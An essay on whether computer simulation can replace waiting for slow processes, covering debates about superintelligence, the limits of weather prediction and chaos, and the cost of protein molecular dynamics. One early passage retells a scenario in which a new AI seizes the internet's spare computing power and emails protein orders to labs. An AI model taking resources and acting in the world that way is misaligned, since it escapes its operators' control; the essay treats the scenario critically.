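# Whether simulation can substitute for waiting on slow physical and biological processes

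## The claim and what a simulation must do

A computer simulation computes how a real process would unfold, without running the process or waiting for it. Weather services, aircraft builders and drug companies all use simulations. It is harder to say whether a simulation can replace watching something slow, such as a tumour under treatment, a battery wearing out or a body growing old. Forecasts about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field, depend heavily on the answer. Such a system might think thousands of times faster than people do, but a cell in a dish would still divide at its usual pace, and the dispute is over whether the system would have to wait for it.

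### A strong claim and a weak one

The idea is older than current AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared human thought with natural selection, which tests a design by building the animal and letting it live or die, so the world acts as its own simulator. People run "what if's" in their heads instead, and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected machines to run the same what-ifs much faster still, and expected a break with the human past as large as the one between people and other animals.

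The strong form of the claim is that a superintelligence can compute an experiment's outcome instead of running the experiment. An early text from the Singularity Institute, which promoted work on superhuman AI, described how this might happen. A new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. In a few more hours it works out how to design artificial proteins, and it emails orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later a courier brings proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced devices. The only wait is for the delivery. The first design works without anyone checking whether the proteins fold as computed.

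In the weak form of the claim, computation removes most of the waiting, while real experiments remain as a check. Companies are pursuing this version now. Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026) describes a plan to join separate models of DNA, proteins, cells and tissues into one simulator, so that scientists can try altering a gene or adding a drug in the computer before they try it in the laboratory. A wrong prediction then leads to a failed experiment, whereas under the strong claim the error goes unnoticed until someone relies on the result. A model good enough for the weak claim may therefore be nowhere near good enough for the strong one.

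### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gave the classic reply in *Thinkism* (2008), on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He imagines a smarter-than-human AI arriving on 12 February 2045 and says that "not much" happens the next day.

Kelly gives three reasons. First, no one could work out how the body functions by reading all the existing literature, because many of the facts aren't in it. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Second, experiments on living things take days, months or years, and no one can hurry a cell's metabolism. The third reason concerns simulation. Kelly grants that people will one day simulate a cell and run the simulation many times faster than the cell itself,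 but they must still test the model against real cells, and that testing happens "in calendar time".

The third reason is the hardest to get around because it holds however fast the computer is, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Kelly draws. Suppose a model needs six years of fresh observation before anyone should trust it, and then answers ten questions that would each have taken a three-year experiment, run one after another. Thirty years of waiting shrink to a little over six. For a single question, the experiment would have been faster. The need for testing therefore delays the use of a simulation without ruling it out, and the testing time per question falls with every further question the same model can answer. However, the later questions have to resemble the ones on which the model passed its tests, and a question about a drug that works by an untried mechanism may not.

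Some of the testing can also use existing observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that thinking can replace many tests, because a better reasoner finds answers in old data or devises a quicker test. Their example is general relativity, which accounted for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit years before the 1919 eclipse observations made the theory famous. They accept, however, that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results.

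Mercury is a favourable case because astronomers had already measured its orbit precisely and the theory left little room for adjustment. In biology, researchers have often not made the decisive measurement.

An earlier answer to Kelly, *Think Twice* (2013), splits the dispute into two questions: how much data a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to. On the first question, it suggests that scientific breakthroughs may need less data than people assume, citing a study in which half of the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits. Those respondents had seen Napoleon before, so 168 bits were enough to pick him out from the faces they remembered. Someone unfamiliar with European history would have learned very little from the portrait. The example therefore supports only the narrower claim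 that a small amount of new data can be enough when someone already has a large amount of relevant data.

### Amodei's limiting factors

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects both the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrows from economics the concept of marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Amodei applies the same reasoning to the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from more intelligence when everything else stays fixed.

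Three of his limiting factors bear directly on simulation:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments must come one after another because each builds on the last. A project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can cut.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Being cleverer would not obviously help.
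- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so unpredictable that even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than today's computers.

He adds two more, human constraints (such as laws on clinical trials) and the laws of physics. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, expects regulation and slow, laborious clinical trials to hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI. Waiting for a permit differs from waiting for a tumour to shrink, though, and a simulation helps with the permit only if the regulator accepts it as evidence.

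Amodei expects that intelligence will increasingly make it possible to get round the limits over the years, for instance through new tests on cells in a dish that answer questions that once required live animals, or new instruments that collect the missing data. He estimates that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times.

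Simulation plays a small part in this forecast. Amodei pictures AI as a virtual biologist who designs experiments and has robots or people run them. He mentions simulations in a parenthesis, as one possible way to reduce the number of rounds of clinical trials. His timetable could be right even if the strong claim is false. He also notes that if medicine doubled the human lifespan within those years, people might not yet know it, because no one would have lived long enough to prove it.

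Some critics find the forecast too cautious, and others find it too optimistic. In a forum discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks. Amodei says only that some delays "may be irreducible", so the objection applies to a stronger claim than his. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach reject as impossible Amodei's suggestion to investors that cancer could end within a decade.

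### Simulating, predicting and testing faster

People who argue about this subject often confuse three ways of answering a question early. A simple example of such a question is whether a new compound will stop a certain bacterium from growing.

A mechanistic simulation uses equations for the parts of a process to compute how the process unfolds over time. Here it would need equations for how the compound enters the cell, what it binds to and how the cell's chemistry responds. It would then compute the state of the cell moment by moment to determine whether growth stops.

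A learned predictor skips the steps in between. Its builders fit a model to results from thousands of compounds already tested on the bacterium, then use it to predict the result for the new one. This can work where no one knows the mechanism, but it depends on past outcomes, and someone had to wait for each of those. Much of the recent work on cells has shifted to this approach. Valence Labs' *The Virtual Cell Comeback* attributes the renewed excitement to models that learn the rules from data, since hand-written rules had left simulations of complete human cells out of reach. Valence Labs builds such models, so it has an interest in the comparison.

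The last option is a faster physical test. A laboratory can grow the bacterium in thousands of tiny wells at once, or measure an early sign of failing growth instead of waiting for the colony to die. Both methods still use the real bacterium, which grows no faster than before, but the laboratory has less to wait for. *Think Twice* also suggests building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes but run faster than its metabolism. Tests on these networks would still be physical experiments, and someone would have to show that the networks behave like the cell.

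Because of this distinction, evidence that faster tests work supports Amodei's forecast but not the strong claim. Similarly, a learned predictor that does well on familiar compounds does not prove that anyone can simulate a cell.

### Five requirements

For a computation to take the place of waiting, five things have to hold.

1. Someone knows the rules by which the process runs, or has enough past outcomes to fit a model in their place.
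2. Someone has measured the starting state.
3. The computation runs faster than the process.
4. The errors stay small enough for the question asked.
5. Someone has validated the model, meaning compared its predictions with observations that were not used to build it.

The rules are much better known in physics than in biology. Physicists have excellent equations for the behaviour of atoms, and in principle these also cover a cell, since it consists of atoms. But solving them for a whole cell would take far too much computation, and an experiment on the real cell is an easier way to get the answer. Biologists lack a set of simpler rules at the level of cells and organs. Pearlman (2026), in *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*, argues that engineers solve for unknowns inside a known framework, while in biology the framework itself is missing. Vas Narasimhan, who runs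 the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, says in Kahan (2026), *Pharma Giant's CEO Cools the Enthusiasm*, that people understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. No one can measure this, so the figure is best read as an experienced person's impression.

A simulation's starting state can be just as hard to get. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, gives the example of a white blood cell chasing bacteria. The best method for studying it records about 20,000 variables but kills the cell, so it can measure each cell only once. Instruments can be fast, harmless to the cell or broad in what they measure, but Plesa finds none that is all three. Even a simulation with perfect rules would therefore have to guess much of the cell's starting state.

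The third requirement has a simple measure, the speed ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{time the real process takes}}{\text{time needed to compute it}}$$

*AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) reports that human drug trials take years, while some AI simulations of them take a month or less. If a trial lasts three years and its simulation takes one month, R, the ratio of trial time to simulation time, is 36. Simulation is faster than the trial whenever R is above 1. If R were 0.5, simulating the same trial would take six years, so running the trial would be faster.

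A project speeds up by less than the ratio R, because R leaves out the time spent collecting the data and checking the model, and applies only to the part of the project that the computation replaces. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. An infinitely fast car would make it three times faster. In general, if a computation can replace waiting that takes up a share p of a project's time, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/R). With R at 36 and p at one half, the factor is a little under 2.

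The last two requirements depend on the question being asked. An error that would make a model unusable for choosing a dose may not matter when ranking ten compounds for further tests. Modellers therefore speak of a context of use, the specific question that a model is trusted to answer. Validation holds for that context, so a new question can require new checks and, if existing observations aren't suitable, waiting for new ones.

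### Exact courses, averages and end states

Predicting one exact course of events is much harder than predicting an average. The chance of correctly predicting every result in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is 1 in 2 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. But a prediction that the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 will be right about 95% of the time. End states can be even easier to predict. Jam stirred into a pudding for long enough turns it evenly pink, whichever path each drop took, so there is no need to compute the paths.

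Small differences in the starting state of a chaotic system grow exponentially, so the system's exact course soon becomes impossible to predict, though averages may remain predictable. This weakens Kelly's objection somewhat, because many useful questions in medicine and engineering are about averages and end states, and a model can answer those without getting every molecule right.

But averaging removes only the errors that cancel. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, a forecast of 500 heads in 1,000 tosses will be off by about 50, and more tosses won't fix it. Similarly, if a simulated trial uses a wrong rule for how the liver breaks down a drug, adding a million simulated patients won't correct the error. A clinical trial also measures how a group of patients fares on average, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug may want to know how she will fare.

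## Weather and the growth of small errors

Weather forecasting comes closer to meeting the five requirements than almost any other attempt to predict nature by computation. Physicists know the equations for moving air, instruments measure the starting state around the clock, and forecasters can check each prediction within days. Forecasts are also quick to compute. AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) reports that GraphCast, a learned predictor from Google DeepMind, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. Ten days contain 14,400 minutes, so GraphCast runs more than 14,000 times faster than the weather it predicts. That speed depends on decades of past observation, because developers train such models on about 40 years of weather records.

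Yet nobody can use this speed to predict rain in Oslo on a particular afternoon next month. After about ten days, AI forecasts often do worse than climatology, the usual weather for the place and date, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). Meteorologists commonly put the limit for any forecast of day-to-day weather at about two weeks. The requirement that fails here is the fourth, that errors stay small enough.

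### The forecast horizon

Take two copies of the atmosphere that differ at the start by a small error δ. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the difference after a time t is about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where λ is the growth rate. The forecast becomes useless once the difference reaches some tolerance Δ, say the distance between a storm over Paris and one over Berlin. Setting $\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$ and solving for T gives the horizon:

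$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Because T depends on the logarithm of the measurement error, even large improvements in measurement increase it only modestly. If instruments become a thousand times more precise, T rises by ln(1000)/λ, or 6.9/λ. An error takes ln(2)/λ, or 0.69/λ, to double, so the increase is about ten doubling times. Another thousandfold improvement would add ten more. Errors of the size in today's forecasts double in about a day, so each such improvement would add about ten days. A faster computer would not increase T, because it changes neither λ nor δ.

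Jeffrey Heninger works through a smaller case for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A pinball bounces between three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, set L = 5 cm apart, with no friction and perfect collisions. Suppose the ball heads for a point a distance b to one side of a disk's centre. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and the bounce turns its path by 2θ. A second ball, displaced sideways by a tiny amount db, strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The two paths then leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other, and by the next disk they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

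$$db_{\text{next}} \ge \frac{2L}{R}\,db = 5\,db$$

Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. In 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows by a factor of $5^{12}$, about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the centre, the other misses. A camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre lets us predict about three bounces, and one a million times sharper would let us predict 12. Still greater precision wouldn't help, because in quantum mechanics fixing the ball's position any more tightly makes its velocity less certain.

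### Lorenz's stronger limit

In the formula, the horizon grows slowly but has no upper bound, so accurate enough measurements could extend a forecast to any date. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere does have a limit, because two nearly identical states become as different as two random ones within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error."

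Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simple version of the argument. Errors in the position of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes brings in smaller eddies, and if their errors double twice as fast, the gain is three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again. Carried on for ever, the sum is

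$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

After ten halvings, which make the boxes about a thousand times narrower, all further refinement put together would add less than ten minutes.

The factor of one half is only for illustration. Slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2017) give a more general calculation. If the energy of the wind at wavenumber k (larger k means smaller eddies) falls off as $k^{-p}$, then the time an error takes to spread to eddies twice as large is proportional to $k^{(p-3)/2}$. For p below 3, these times shrink as the eddies get smaller, and their sum is finite. With p at 5/3, the value for Lorenz's turbulent flow, each time is 0.63 times the one for eddies twice as large, and the sum is 2.7 times its largest term. With p at 3, the times are all equal, so their sum has no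 limit. In the real atmosphere, p is near 5/3 for features smaller than about 400 km and near 3 for larger ones, so the case for a hard limit depends on the small features.

Palmer writes that, as of 2024, no one knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, strictly have this property. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) judge from simulations and past forecasts that the effect is real but intermittent. Forecasters can often predict when it will occur by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starts, and watching how quickly the forecasts diverge.

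The two-week figure is even less certain. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces it to atmospheric models of the 1960s, in which errors doubled in five days, and describes it as a reasonable extrapolation from those models rather than a result of fundamental physics. In one set of those early runs, predictability vanished after 19 to 29 days, depending on the kind of error the modellers introduced. Lorenz's estimate was "perhaps three weeks", and he warned that he couldn't rigorously defend some of his assumptions. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory that guarantees the eventual loss of predictability doesn't give its rate.

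### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026) challenge the two-week figure most directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They searched for a starting state that would have let GraphCast follow the real weather for longer.

Their search began from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model. They ran GraphCast forward for two days and compared every six-hour step with the actual weather. Then they calculated how each number in the starting state should change to reduce the error, changed it slightly, and ran the forecast again. After 100 rounds they lengthened the run by three days and continued.

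They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020, with runs of up to 14 days. At ten days the average error was 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91%. For 61 of the dates they used more precise arithmetic and fitted runs of 32 days. The pattern of high and low pressure in the middle of the atmosphere then stayed measurably better than in the ordinary forecasts for 33 days. The skill lasted 27.5 days by the usual standard for practical usefulness, which is a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and observed departures from normal.

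These runs were not forecasts, because Vonich and Hakim needed the weather of the days after 1 June to find the starting state for 1 June. The 32-day runs therefore became possible only once the 32 days were over, and saved no waiting. Vonich and Hakim say that nobody yet knows how to find such states in real time, and two of their results suggest that it would be hard. When they added the average correction to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%. Most of the benefit came from adjustments specific to each day, and the resemblance between one day's adjustments and those of later days faded within a day or two.

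Much of each fitted correction probably compensates for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim fed the same 732 starting states to Pangu-Weather, a learned predictor from Huawei with a different design. At four days its error fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two snapshots that GraphCast takes in and runs on a finer grid. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, Pangu-Weather had improved about as much as GraphCast, but the larger sample did not confirm that result.

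Vonich and Hakim draw the bolder conclusion that small-scale errors may disturb the large scales less than Lorenz supposed. They reason that if the atmosphere really lost all trace of its starting state within two weeks, no starting state should produce a run that tracks it for a month. This is a serious argument, but the fitting had a great deal of freedom. The starting state contains over ten million adjustable numbers, and tiny changes have large effects later in a chaotic model, so someone who knows the later weather can adjust the start until the model matches it. They reply that the run being matched contains about 60 times as many numbers as the start. They also find that the average correction makes physical sense, since it strengthens a tropical circulation that other evidence suggests ERA5 makes too weak. Even so, their grid points are one degree apart, roughly 110 km at the equator,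 which leaves out thunderstorms and everything else of that size. They limit their claim to large weather patterns for that reason, but Lorenz's errors are supposed to come from the scales that the grid leaves out.

### AI models without the butterfly effect

GraphCast's behaviour is evidence about the atmosphere only if errors grow in the model as they do in real air. In June 2026, Selz and Craig tested this in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* on six AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They compared these with ICON, a mechanistic simulation developed in Germany. They ran every model in groups of five runs, starting from the weather of 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America. The starting states within each group differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty.

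In the finest version of ICON, with grid points 2.5 km apart, the differences in wind energy grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Pangu-Weather and the larger Aurora did not show this rapid growth. Selz and Craig then varied the size of the starting error and measured how long the forecasts stayed useful. In ICON, run on a coarser grid to save computing, that time levelled off at 12 to 13 days as the error shrank. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora it kept lengthening, with no sign of a limit.

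GraphCast showed a predictability limit of about 15 days, but its fast early error growth was an artifact of the computation, not a property of the atmosphere. The growth came from numerical noise spread across the globe, with no link to rainfall. When Selz and Craig moved the model from a graphics processor to an ordinary one, the noise shrank and the limit shifted to about 17 days. In two other models, the fast growth vanished completely after the same switch.

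Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked at four newer models that generate a range of possible forecasts, and they too report that the rapid early growth is missing. Their evidence for this is limited because only one of the models could have shown such growth. In the other three, the small-scale differences were already about as large as they could get at the first step.

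*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Weather records are coarse and leave out the small, fast motions through which errors spread. To test whether this matters, the researchers built a toy atmosphere of 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones, then trained 12 otherwise identical networks on records of it that varied in completeness. The networks trained on complete records reproduced the fast error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals. The official versions of Pangu-Weather follow the same pattern. The version with 24-hour steps stays skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps shows something close to the butterfly effect and stays skilful for 2.0 days.

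This complicates the idea that a better simulation is a more faithful one. A learned predictor can forecast large patterns well because it has learned the average effect of the small motions without following them. For the same reason, slow error growth in GraphCast isn't enough to establish how predictable the real atmosphere is. Selz and Craig trust mechanistic models more on this question and cite Vonich and Hakim for the alternative view. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that mechanistic models also have faults, and that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with one.

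The dispute hardly matters yet for everyday forecasts. Lorenz's mechanism takes over only when the starting error falls to about a tenth of its present size. Until then, most forecast error comes from ordinary errors in the large patterns, as Durran and Gingrich (2014) also concluded from simulations of two winter storms. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that a tenfold cut in the starting error would extend forecast skill outside the tropics to about 15 days. Better instruments and better use of their data could still extend forecasts by a matter of days.

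### Prediction and control

Heninger analysed pinball to show that some skills have a ceiling that no intelligence can raise. A superintelligence with sharper cameras and better-machined parts might beat people at predicting where the ball goes after eight bounces, but after 12 it would be guessing too. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the rules are simple geometry that everyone already knows.

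Critics mostly accept the calculation but dispute its importance. One objection is that people face the same chaos and still manage to plan, so chaos alone can't show that a smarter planner would gain little. A farmer who can't forecast August's rain can irrigate, and a sensible adviser, human or artificial, would look for plans that work however the unpredictable part turns out.

Heninger himself points out that expert pinball players keep the ball away from the disks by catching it on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. Each catch also wipes out the accumulated error. Some critics go further and argue that chaos makes a system easier to steer, since a tiny push has a large effect later. That works only if the controller keeps measuring and pushing. If the controller stops, small errors start growing again, and the horizon formula applies from that moment.

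The disagreement therefore depends on how often an important goal requires a long stretch of chaotic events with no chance to look and correct, which nobody has counted. Control can make a good outcome likely without making it arrive any sooner. The pinball player still has to play at the speed of the ball, and a doctor who adjusts a treatment every week as the patient responds still needs all the weeks. Control does help a simulation indirectly, because a system kept within narrow bounds is easier to compute ahead of time than the same system left alone.

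### Climate, growth and ageing

The third reply to Heninger is that averages can be predictable even when individual events aren't, and climate is the standard example. No one can predict whether 10 January five years from now will be wet in Oslo, but January there will be colder than July. The seasons depend on the height of the sun, so small errors in measuring today's wind don't affect that prediction.

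In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for two simulated years and checked whether the weather stayed realistic. They did not measure forecast skill. FourCastNet's temperatures reached impossible values after eight days. Pangu-Weather stayed stable but lost its seasons, while Aurora kept them throughout. When the researchers gave Aurora a picture of a cat in place of a starting state, it still settled into realistic weather. When they gave it the weather of 1 January with a date of 1 June, its temperatures moved to summer values within days. Its seasons came almost entirely from the date, and a version trained without the date had no seasons. These runs are therefore no evidence that such a model could predict a climate unlike the one in its training records.

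How far ahead a forecast can reach depends on the quantity being forecast, and some patterns that change more slowly than daily weather can be predicted more than two weeks ahead. ECMWF reported that by 2013 its ensemble could predict the Madden–Julian oscillation, a belt of cloud and rain that travels around the tropics, up to about 27 days ahead. It could also predict, months ahead, monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

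The same goes for living things. The molecules in a cell collide chaotically, so no computer will ever follow one water molecule for long. The cell's growth can still be predictable, and simulated cells can divide at repeatable times. Cells and bodies constantly correct disturbances. When a person gets too warm, for example, sweating brings their temperature back down. For a quantity corrected in this way, λ in the horizon formula is negative, so differences shrink and the starting error never reaches the tolerance.

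Correction is limited, however, when a system can settle into more than one state and a small event decides which. A mutation in a single cell may or may not start a tumour, and a model that predicts roughly how many tumours will occur in a population may still be unable to predict who will develop one.

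## Simulating protein motion atom by atom

Simulating a protein's motion takes far longer than the motion itself, whereas weather models run far faster than the weather.

A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. Many proteins have to change shape to work. An enzyme, for example, may close around the molecule it acts on. A drug may work by jamming a protein in one position. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the folded shape, but a chemist can't work out from a single shape how often the protein opens or how long it stays open. Chemists can study those questions with molecular dynamics (MD), a mechanistic simulation that computes the forces on all the atoms and moves them in tiny steps.

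### One time step

A simulation begins with a position and a velocity for every atom in the protein and in the water around it. Most of the computation goes into simulating the water. In *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, Shaw, Dror and colleagues simulated BPTI, a small cattle protein with 892 atoms, surrounded by 4,215 water molecules.

The computer first works out the force on each atom from a force field, a set of formulas with adjustable constants. One group of formulas covers the chemical bonds, which behave roughly like springs. Another covers the van der Waals force, which matters only between close neighbours, and a third covers the electrical force, which acts between all pairs of atoms. The computer then moves each atom according to Newton's laws. If an atom has mass m, position x, velocity v and force F, its position after a short time Δt is about

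$$x(t+\Delta t) = x(t) + v(t)\,\Delta t + \frac{F(t)}{2m}\,\Delta t^2$$

With the atoms in their new places, the computer calculates the forces again, updates the velocities and repeats.

This formula works only if the force hardly changes during the step. A hydrogen atom bonded to carbon vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). A step of 10 femtoseconds would carry the atom far past the point where the bond should have pulled it back, and the errors would soon grow out of control. Modellers therefore use steps of about 1 to 2 femtoseconds. They can lengthen the step slightly by fixing the lengths of the bonds to hydrogen, which removes the fastest vibrations. This allowed Shaw and colleagues to use steps of 2.5 femtoseconds. Steps of 4 femtoseconds are also in use, but decades of work on longer steps have not got beyond the femtosecond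 scale, according to *Transferable Generative Models Bridge Femtosecond to Nanosecond Time-Step Molecular Dynamics* (Viguera Diez, Schreiner and Olsson, 2025).

At 2 femtoseconds a step, one millisecond of motion needs

$$\frac{10^{-3}}{2\times 10^{-15}} = 5\times 10^{11} \text{ steps}$$

### A billion times slower than the molecule

With more processors, a simulation can include more atoms, because each processor handles one box of space and exchanges data mainly with its neighbours. The time steps can't be split up this way, because each step starts from the positions the previous one produced. Swinburne (2024), in *ParSplice*, notes that molecular dynamics programs can handle billions or even trillions of atoms, but that extending the simulated time remains a long-standing problem. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) explains that the main way to speed up a run is still to finish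 each step sooner.

D. E. Shaw Research built a supercomputer, Anton, solely for simulations of this kind and wired much of the force calculation into its chips. The first Anton, which began running in 2008, simulated 16.4 microseconds a day for a system of 23,558 atoms, while ordinary computer clusters at the time managed about 0.1 in practice. Its simulation of the protein BPTI covered 1,031 microseconds, compared with 10 for the longest earlier protein simulation in this much detail. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) describes a successor that simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds a day.

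At that rate a millisecond takes ten days and a full second takes about 27 years. The speed ratio is

$$R = \frac{10^{-4}\text{ s}}{86{,}400\text{ s}} \approx 1.2\times 10^{-9}$$

so the simulation runs nearly a billion times slower than the molecule.

Better chips can narrow the gap but can't close it. To simulate the molecule as fast as it moves, a computer would have to finish each 2-femtosecond step in 2 femtoseconds. Light travels 0.6 micrometres in that time, less than the length of a typical bacterium. Parts of the computer further apart than that could not exchange the atoms' new positions in time for the next step. Even a superintelligence with excellent hardware would have to skip steps to simulate the motion faster than it happens.

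R understates MD's usefulness, though, because simulation can save the time spent preparing samples and collecting data, which is far longer than the millisecond the protein takes to move. Experimental results also often lack the atomic detail that a simulation provides. Lewis, Hempel and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning*, note that single-molecule experiments need specially made molecules and a lot of measuring time. Ten days of computing can be preferable, provided the result is correct.

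### Wrong forces and missed events

An MD result can be wrong for two independent reasons. First, the force field only approximates the quantum physics that governs real atoms, so the simulated protein may settle into the wrong shapes. Second, sampling may be insufficient, meaning the run is too short to reach every important shape or to visit each one often enough to measure how common it is. A longer run improves sampling but doesn't make the force field more accurate.

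Shaw and colleagues simulated one microsecond of the protein GB3's motion on Anton and one microsecond on an ordinary cluster, using the same force field. From each run, they estimated how much 55 of the protein's amino acids move. The two sets of estimates nearly agreed, and both were close to laboratory measurements. Molecular dynamics is chaotic, so only averages are predictable, as with climate. The two runs followed different paths, and their estimates differed slightly because each run included some rare events that the other didn't.

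A microsecond is only a mild test of a force field, however, and Shaw and colleagues left open how accurate existing force fields would be over much longer times. Lewis and colleagues used two of them to simulate complexin II, a floppy protein involved in the release of signals between nerve cells, for about 5 microseconds. One force field made the protein rigid and compact, while the other tended to break up parts of the structure that experiments had established. The simulations were probably too short to converge, so some of the disagreement may have come from limited sampling rather than the force fields.

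More accurate forces make sampling harder because each step takes longer to compute. *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024) describes a simulation of 540,000 copper atoms with forces close to quantum accuracy. The simulation ran on 12,000 computer nodes, and at 149 nanoseconds per day, simulating a millisecond would take 18 years.

### Reaching rare events

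A protein may fluctuate around one shape for a millisecond and then switch to another in a small fraction of that time. An ordinary simulation therefore uses nearly all its steps on the fluctuations rather than the switch. Methods that avoid this waste are called enhanced sampling.

One approach is to push the molecule. Suppose a protein is closed once for every 1,000 times it is open. The modeller adds an artificial energy that makes the closed shape 1,000 times more likely relative to the open one, so the simulation spends about half its time in each. Dividing the closed count by 1,000 then recovers the true proportion. In general, if the bias multiplies the probability of each structure x by $e^{-v(x)}$, the unbiased average of any quantity A is

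$$\langle A\rangle = \frac{\langle A\,e^{v}\rangle_{\text{biased}}}{\langle e^{v}\rangle_{\text{biased}}}$$

The modeller has to know which way to push. Viguera Diez and colleagues warn that a push that speeds up one process may hide another. Pushing also changes how fast the molecule moves, so the method gives reliable populations but gives reliable rates only under restrictive conditions.

Another approach uses many short runs. Suppose a protein stays closed for a millisecond on average, and its chance of opening doesn't depend on how long it has already been closed. Then 1,000 runs of 10 microseconds add up to 10 milliseconds and contain about ten openings. On 1,000 computers, they take no longer than a single run. A Markov state model extends this idea to many shapes. Researchers sort the structures into groups, count how often the runs pass from one group to another within a fixed time,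 and use the probabilities estimated from these counts to calculate the long-term behaviour. In the method that Swinburne discusses, different processors compute short pieces of motion in parallel, and the method joins them into one long trajectory.

Many short simulations run in parallel can replace one long one when the question is about statistics and the molecule's motion soon stops depending on its past. This shortens the wait but doesn't necessarily reduce the total computing, and a model built from these runs will lack any shape that none of them reaches.

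### BioEmu: shapes without motion

In 2025 Lewis and colleagues at Microsoft published BioEmu, a machine-learning model that predicts a protein's structures without simulating its motion. Given an amino acid sequence, it generates each structure about as often as the real protein should adopt it. It makes each one by starting from random noise and removing the noise in 30 to 50 steps. Because it starts afresh for every structure, it can't get stuck in one shape as an MD run can.

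They trained it first on AlphaFold's predicted structures, then on more than 200 milliseconds of MD simulation covering thousands of proteins, and finally on about 500,000 laboratory measurements of how stable small proteins are.

One test used long Anton simulations of 12 proteins that fold unusually fast. For each protein, a version of the model was trained on the other 11 and then tested on that one. The MD runs would have taken between 2,000 and more than 100,000 hours on a graphics processor. The model took between less than a minute and about an hour to draw 10,000 structures. Its average error in free energy was 0.74 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol).

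Free energy is a way of expressing how common two shapes are relative to each other. If ΔG is the free energy of shape A minus that of shape B, then

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{-\Delta G/k_BT}$$

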